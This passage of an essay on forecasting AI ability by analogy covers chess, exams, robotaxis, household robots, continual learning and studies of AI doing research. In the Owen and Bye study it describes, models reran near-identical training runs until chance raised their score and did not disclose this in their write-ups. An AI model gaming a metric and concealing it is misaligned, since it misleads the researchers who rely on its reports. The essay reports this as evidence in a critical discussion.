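5. The administrator works out the forecast by a fixed rule, which in this study was to take the outcome of the case with the highest similarity rating.

The method's forecasts for eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement and the 28% expected from guessing. It got 92% of forecasts right for a dispute between two countries over water but only 8% for a telephone company takeover, and it did worse than unaided judgement on a nurses' pay dispute.

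Forecast accuracy depended more on good analogies than on years of experience. In their 2004 working paper, Green and Armstrong report that experts' forecasts were 38% accurate when they could think of only one similar case and 56% accurate when they could think of two or more. Accuracy reached 60% when experts had at least two cases and direct experience of the closest one, though this figure is based on only 23 forecasts. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less. Using every case instead of only the closest reduced accuracy to about 40%.

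The fixed rule also helped. In the 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time. They would have been right 45% of the time if they had followed the rule.

Eight conflicts are a small sample, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. Experts who could recall several similar cases may also have known more about the subject, so the analogies may not fully explain why their forecasts were more accurate.

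They retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows how the method could help predict dates. His team was designing a school curriculum and expected to need between 18 and 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked an experienced member how similar teams had done. The member recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team's own project took eight years.

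The useful analogies in that story were other curriculum projects, whose outcomes the team member already knew. Comparing an AI model to a child learning physics is different, because we know the outcome only for the child. If someone thinks a model will fail at a task until it has a body, the closest past cases are earlier forecasts of that kind. These include the failed predictions about arithmetic and the object on LeCun's table, as well as correct ones, such as Dreyfus's doubts about hand-written rules and Chollet's view that more pretraining would not solve ARC-AGI-1.

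Before considering what each case implies, the forecaster should rate how similar it is to the new claim and choose a rule for combining the cases. Several of the failed predictions closely match a claim about answering written questions, but none closely matches a claim about gripping a wet glass. For the gripping claim, the forecaster should look instead at how earlier robots progressed on similar tasks.

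## What systems in use show about exams, driving, robots and jobs

Several comparisons with people are old enough to check against machines that customers now pay to use. The oldest of them is about chess.

### Chess, exams and school years

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had developed an early chess program, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". People who play chess well can usually plan and concentrate, so it was natural to expect the same of a machine that played well. That year Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

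It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second and do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter had been wrong about chess in 1979, though he later foresaw how programs would beat the Winograd schemas. He guessed that a chess program able to beat anyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

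OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and many people took this as a sign that it could soon do much of a lawyer's work. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later pointed out that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam. He estimated that among those who passed, GPT-4 was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays, which are closer to legal work than the multiple-choice questions.

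In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Hardly anyone who knows enough law to pass the bar exam would make up decisions by accident, so the exam wasn't designed to test for it.

A more direct test is to give models the job. Staff at Epoch AI have given models some of their own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to each other. In early 2026, a researcher there found that AI failed every task he set it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that by October the best models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two strongest on Epoch's general index, met the standard for an employee.

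Epoch is only one employer, but results elsewhere are similar. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks with checkable outcomes, the best pass rate listed by the data company Snorkel AI is 38%, for Claude Opus 5.5. Models like this would do extremely well on the written exams for many of the same professions. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference partly to benchmark designers favouring tasks that are easy to grade, and partly to developers sometimes training models for the test.

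Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* described GPT-2 as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler. Effective compute had grown by several orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he expected it to grow by about as much again by the end of 2027. He argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher. He admitted that comparisons between AI and human intelligence are flawed, but thought this one was still informative.

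School years don't measure distances in ability, and the growth of effective compute doesn't show how far an AI researcher is above a high-schooler. If the distance were twice what Aschenbrenner assumed, the same trend would take twice as long to cover it. A model's level also varies from task to task. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could answer college-level questions but was behind six-year-olds on visual puzzles, and the models that proved famous conjectures in 2026 belong to the same generation as those that fell short at Epoch.

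The forecast may still come true. It has a year left to run, and AI already does a growing share of AI research. If the forecast does come true, Aschenbrenner will deserve credit for expecting effective compute to keep growing and to keep making AI more capable, but he could have predicted both without comparing AI to students.

### Twenty hours of driving lessons

Pessimists about AI progress cite the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. The figure is a little low, since California makes learners under 18 practise for at least 50 hours, but the difference is tiny compared with the amount of driving robotaxi companies needed. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. Its successor, Waymo, opened a service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By then its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

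The usual objection to comparing self-driving cars' data with a teenager's 20 hours of driving lessons is that the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how things move. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel replies that even if those years count, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Whether he is right depends on how much of those years counts as learning to drive. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 20 million road miles took 800,000 hours. That is 40,000 times the hours of lessons, but only about nine times the waking hours.

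The 10 billion simulated miles amount to 400 million hours, over 4,000 times the teenager's waking life, which is within Patel's range. So the disagreement is largely about whether simulated practice counts, as Byrnes argued it should for AlphaZero. Hours are also a crude measure here, because the teenager spent most of hers away from roads, while a simulator can run slight variations of one junction thousands of times.

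The teenager and the robotaxi also have to meet different standards. Per mile driven, American drivers aged 16 to 19 are nearly three times as likely as older drivers to be in a fatal crash. Parents and insurers accept this risk because new drivers improve, but no city would license a robotaxi fleet with that fatal crash rate. Waymo reports that its cars had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Some of the extra data presumably went into reaching that level of safety, so not all of it is evidence that machines learn slowly.

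In February 2026 Waymo said it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, most of them in China. LeCun is still right that no car learns to drive as a teenager does, but driverless taxis didn't require that ability. Engineers built them using far more data than a teenager needs, detailed maps, and sensors that no person has.

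The comparison was a better guide to how the service would spread. A teenager who passes her driving test in Phoenix can drive in Boston the following week, but Waymo has prepared for each city separately and took more than five years to expand from its first metropolitan area to its sixth.

Elon Musk, an optimist about self-driving cars, has long argued that because people drive using eyes and a brain, a car should need only cameras and a neural network. In 2019 he said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car. Musk's argument is sound about what is possible, since people drive without laser sensors, but it gave him no basis for predicting when cars would do the same. A company that was willing to use extra sensors was offering robotaxi rides years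 before Tesla.

### Moravec's paradox and robots

Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He explained this contrast, which became known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. The brain carries out the older skills unconsciously, so they feel effortless and people underestimate how much machinery an engineer would have to reproduce.

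In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker applied this to jobs, predicting that machines would threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. Three decades later, he looks right about gardeners and cooks but less right about receptionists, much of whose work is conversation. He seems to have grouped receptionists with cooks because people find both jobs fairly easy to learn.

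Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects that nobody has tested the paradox properly. Researchers mostly study tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy for both, or to those that neither can do, such as predicting earthquakes. So a pattern among the tasks they study may not hold for tasks in general.

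The evolutionary explanation also gets part of the order wrong. Animals could see long before anyone could speak, yet programs were good at recognizing faces several years before they could write a coherent essay. A simpler explanation is that developers had data for some skills and not for others. The internet is full of text and labelled pictures but has almost no record of the forces in a hand folding a shirt.

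Patel has a good argument that robots' bodies are not the main obstacle. A person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control, so existing arms must be able to do a lot of useful work when controlled well. He adds that the millions of hours of demonstrations developers have collected have not been enough for complex, open-ended tasks. The human operator has learned from a lifetime of using her own hands, and the robot's software lacks that knowledge.

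Robots have done best where people control the surroundings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That rate is useful in a factory, where a worker can deal with the parts the robot misses. But if a robot got each step of a 20-step chore right 96% of the time and could not correct its mistakes, it would finish the chore only 44% of the time.

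Homes are harder for robots. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could tidy unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, though not reliably. Its training data included about 400 hours from mobile robots in around 100 homes, plus data from other robots and the web. Later that year a contest called the BEHAVIOR Challenge gave entrants 10,000 human demonstrations of 50 household chores in a simulator. The winning program scored 26%, with credit for partly finished chores. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, its $20,000 household robot, and told buyers that a remote human operator could take over for chores the robot hadn't learned.

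Moravec's paradox therefore remains a fair description of robots in homes. Moravec's explanation, based on the age of the skill, and the explanation based on data both predicted slow progress, so the record so far doesn't favor either. Their predictions should differ as companies collect more demonstrations. If household robots improve with data about as steadily as language models did, the age of the skill will have had little to do with the slow progress.

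### The saxophone

In Patel's best-known argument about jobs, the missing ingredient is continual learning. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he says a child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. Suppose instead that a teacher sent each pupil away at the first mistake and gave notes on what had gone wrong to the next pupil, who had never touched a saxophone. No pupil would ever play well, however good the notes became. Patel says users have to teach language models this way, because all they can do is improve the prompt.

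He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them 5 out of 10. After he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, a model did get better at his style, but it lost the improvement when the session ended. He concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

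In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he thought the gap was one of degree. He argued that people learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. He thought models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. In software engineering, models were failing at tasks that took a person three hours, which is too little time to learn much about an employer.

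Amodei replied to Patel that a long prompt and broad training may be enough. They disagree mostly about how much of a job can be written down.

Patel gave dates, unlike most people who make such arguments. He thought there was a 50% chance that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes by 2028, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. His date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person was 2032. The table compares these with other forecasts.

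| Forecaster | What AI will do | By | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic (2025) | Reliably use a computer for jobs such as a person's taxes | End of 2026 | Looks wrong |
| Amodei (January 2026) | Replace the work of all software developers | January 2027 | Looks wrong |
| Patel (2025) | A small business's taxes, even odds | 2028 | Open |
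| One of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario (2025) | Flexible learning on the job, even odds | End of 2028 | Open |
| Patel (2025) | Learn any white-collar job as a person does, even odds | 2032 | Open |
| Karpathy (2025) | Work as an employee does | About 2035 | Open |

Patel bet against the forecast by Douglas and Bricken. He argued that a model would have to work for perhaps two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and that there was no internet-sized dataset of people using computers to train on. Progress was faster than his argument suggests, but too slow to meet the date Douglas and Bricken forecast. Amodei told him in early 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the best score Snorkel AI lists is 44%, for Claude Opus 5, and few people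 would let a system with that score file their taxes unsupervised.

As for Amodei's forecast, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. This is rapid improvement, but the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks, so they had not replaced OpenAI's developers.

### Learning from practice

None of these results tests learning itself. Epoch AI built a test of learning around Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, played mostly with cards. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times and tries to complete as many of 21 objectives as possible. Only the last two attempts count. The model can't keep all ten attempts in its working memory, so it has to write notes for itself, which is very close to Patel's saxophone lessons.

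At first the results were as he would have predicted. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that the models' scores stayed flat over 30 attempts, far below an experienced human player's 20 objectives. The models kept using similar decks of cards instead of experimenting in the early games. Giving them an expert's written advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

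Three months later this had changed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in one setting Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, and that other leading models completed two or three more. GPT-6 Astra's average score was higher than the median score of 13 people who had played under similar conditions. Models had become better at writing and using notes.

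These results count against the strong form of Patel's argument, that notes can't produce anything close to human learning, but they count less against his forecast for 2032. Ten games take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours, about a week's work, and almost everything in a card game can be put into words. His video editor learns for six months, partly from things like a client's reaction to a joke. Patel predicted that written summaries would work worst in jobs like that, and nobody has yet tested models on such a job for six months.

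Customers may also get some of the benefits of continual learning without it, because developers keep replacing models with better ones. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models could barely win this strategy video game a few months earlier, and now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. This didn't require any single model to improve with practice. A new model won't know a particular firm's habits any better than the old one did, but for many tasks a more capable model is more useful than a mediocre one with experience.

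### Two studies of AI doing research

AI research is a useful test of learning on the job because researchers have to keep adjusting their plans to results. The findings of two studies from October 2026 seem to conflict on how well models do this.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor. The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The researchers gave 24 human experts the same limits and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. Models' efficiency by this measure had doubled about every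 three months since December 2025.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder task. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper, which neither model had seen. Sol's method, apparently copied from older ones, achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither was open about this in its write-up. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better but still fell short of its result.

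The studies used different models, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the two that Owen and Bye tested without the paper. The studies also measured different abilities. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The models mostly adjusted or combined known methods. But the human experts didn't invent anything either, so these tasks didn't require it. Owen and Bye's task did require an invention, and they compared the models with a paper that had succeeded. Most human projects don't produce a result that good, and a new team of people with the same 3,000 hours might also have failed.

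A clear score appeared to help the models too. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. However, the experts had been able to see the rule, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The models also took too little account of chance. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely checked. This is a milder version of the behaviour that Owen and Bye found.

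TasteVal's evidence about learning supports Amodei. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, yet 43% of Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21% of runs by GPT-5, a 2025 model. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an earlier study that supports Patel. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors rejected both results. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims on the first day. When automated reviews pointed out problems, they added caveats and carried on in the same direction. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging and may have preferred their own approach, but a good supervisor would also fault a human researcher for ignoring criticism.

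Models can speed up research without being able to do all of it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people trying to make a training program run faster got as far in 4.4 hours with Fable 5 as others did in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. METR also examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one counts models Anthropic has not released.

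The *AI 2027* writer expected continual learning four years sooner than Patel did, mainly because he thought AI would speed up the research needed to achieve it. METR's finding is some evidence for the earlier date, but it concerns abilities that are easy to measure, unlike learning a client's taste over six months.

### What deployment can measure

A product in use is good evidence that machines can do a task, though the lack of one is weaker evidence that they can't. If passengers pay to ride in cars with nobody at the wheel, and the cars seldom crash, then machines can drive, at least on those streets. Forecasters need only check how much people are helping out of sight. Waymo employs remote staff to advise its cars in unclear situations, and when the robot Neo loads a buyer's dishwasher, a person may be controlling it remotely. Forecasters would learn more from published figures on how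 often a company's staff step in than from its sales figures.

The absence of a product is much weaker evidence about ability, because it can have many other causes. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The driverless car then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. Anyone who judged Cruise's ability by its number of rides would have concluded that it fell to zero within days, although the software was no worse than it had been the week before.

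Because of cost, usage can overstate or understate what AI can do. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Few other employers would pay that, so heavy use inside an AI company is a poor guide to use elsewhere. A cheap model that does a job badly may also spread faster than an expensive one that does it well.

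Liability and demand help explain why AI has not replaced radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. AI had become very good at finding many particular conditions, but radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, and hospitals want somebody who can take responsibility for a diagnosis. Doctors also order more scans as scans become quicker and cheaper. Hinton later said that he had been talking only about reading images, which he predicted much more accurately than the need for new radiologists.

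Patel expects something similar in programming. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes them more productive. Higher demand would not show that models still can't program, because companies may order much more software if it becomes cheaper.
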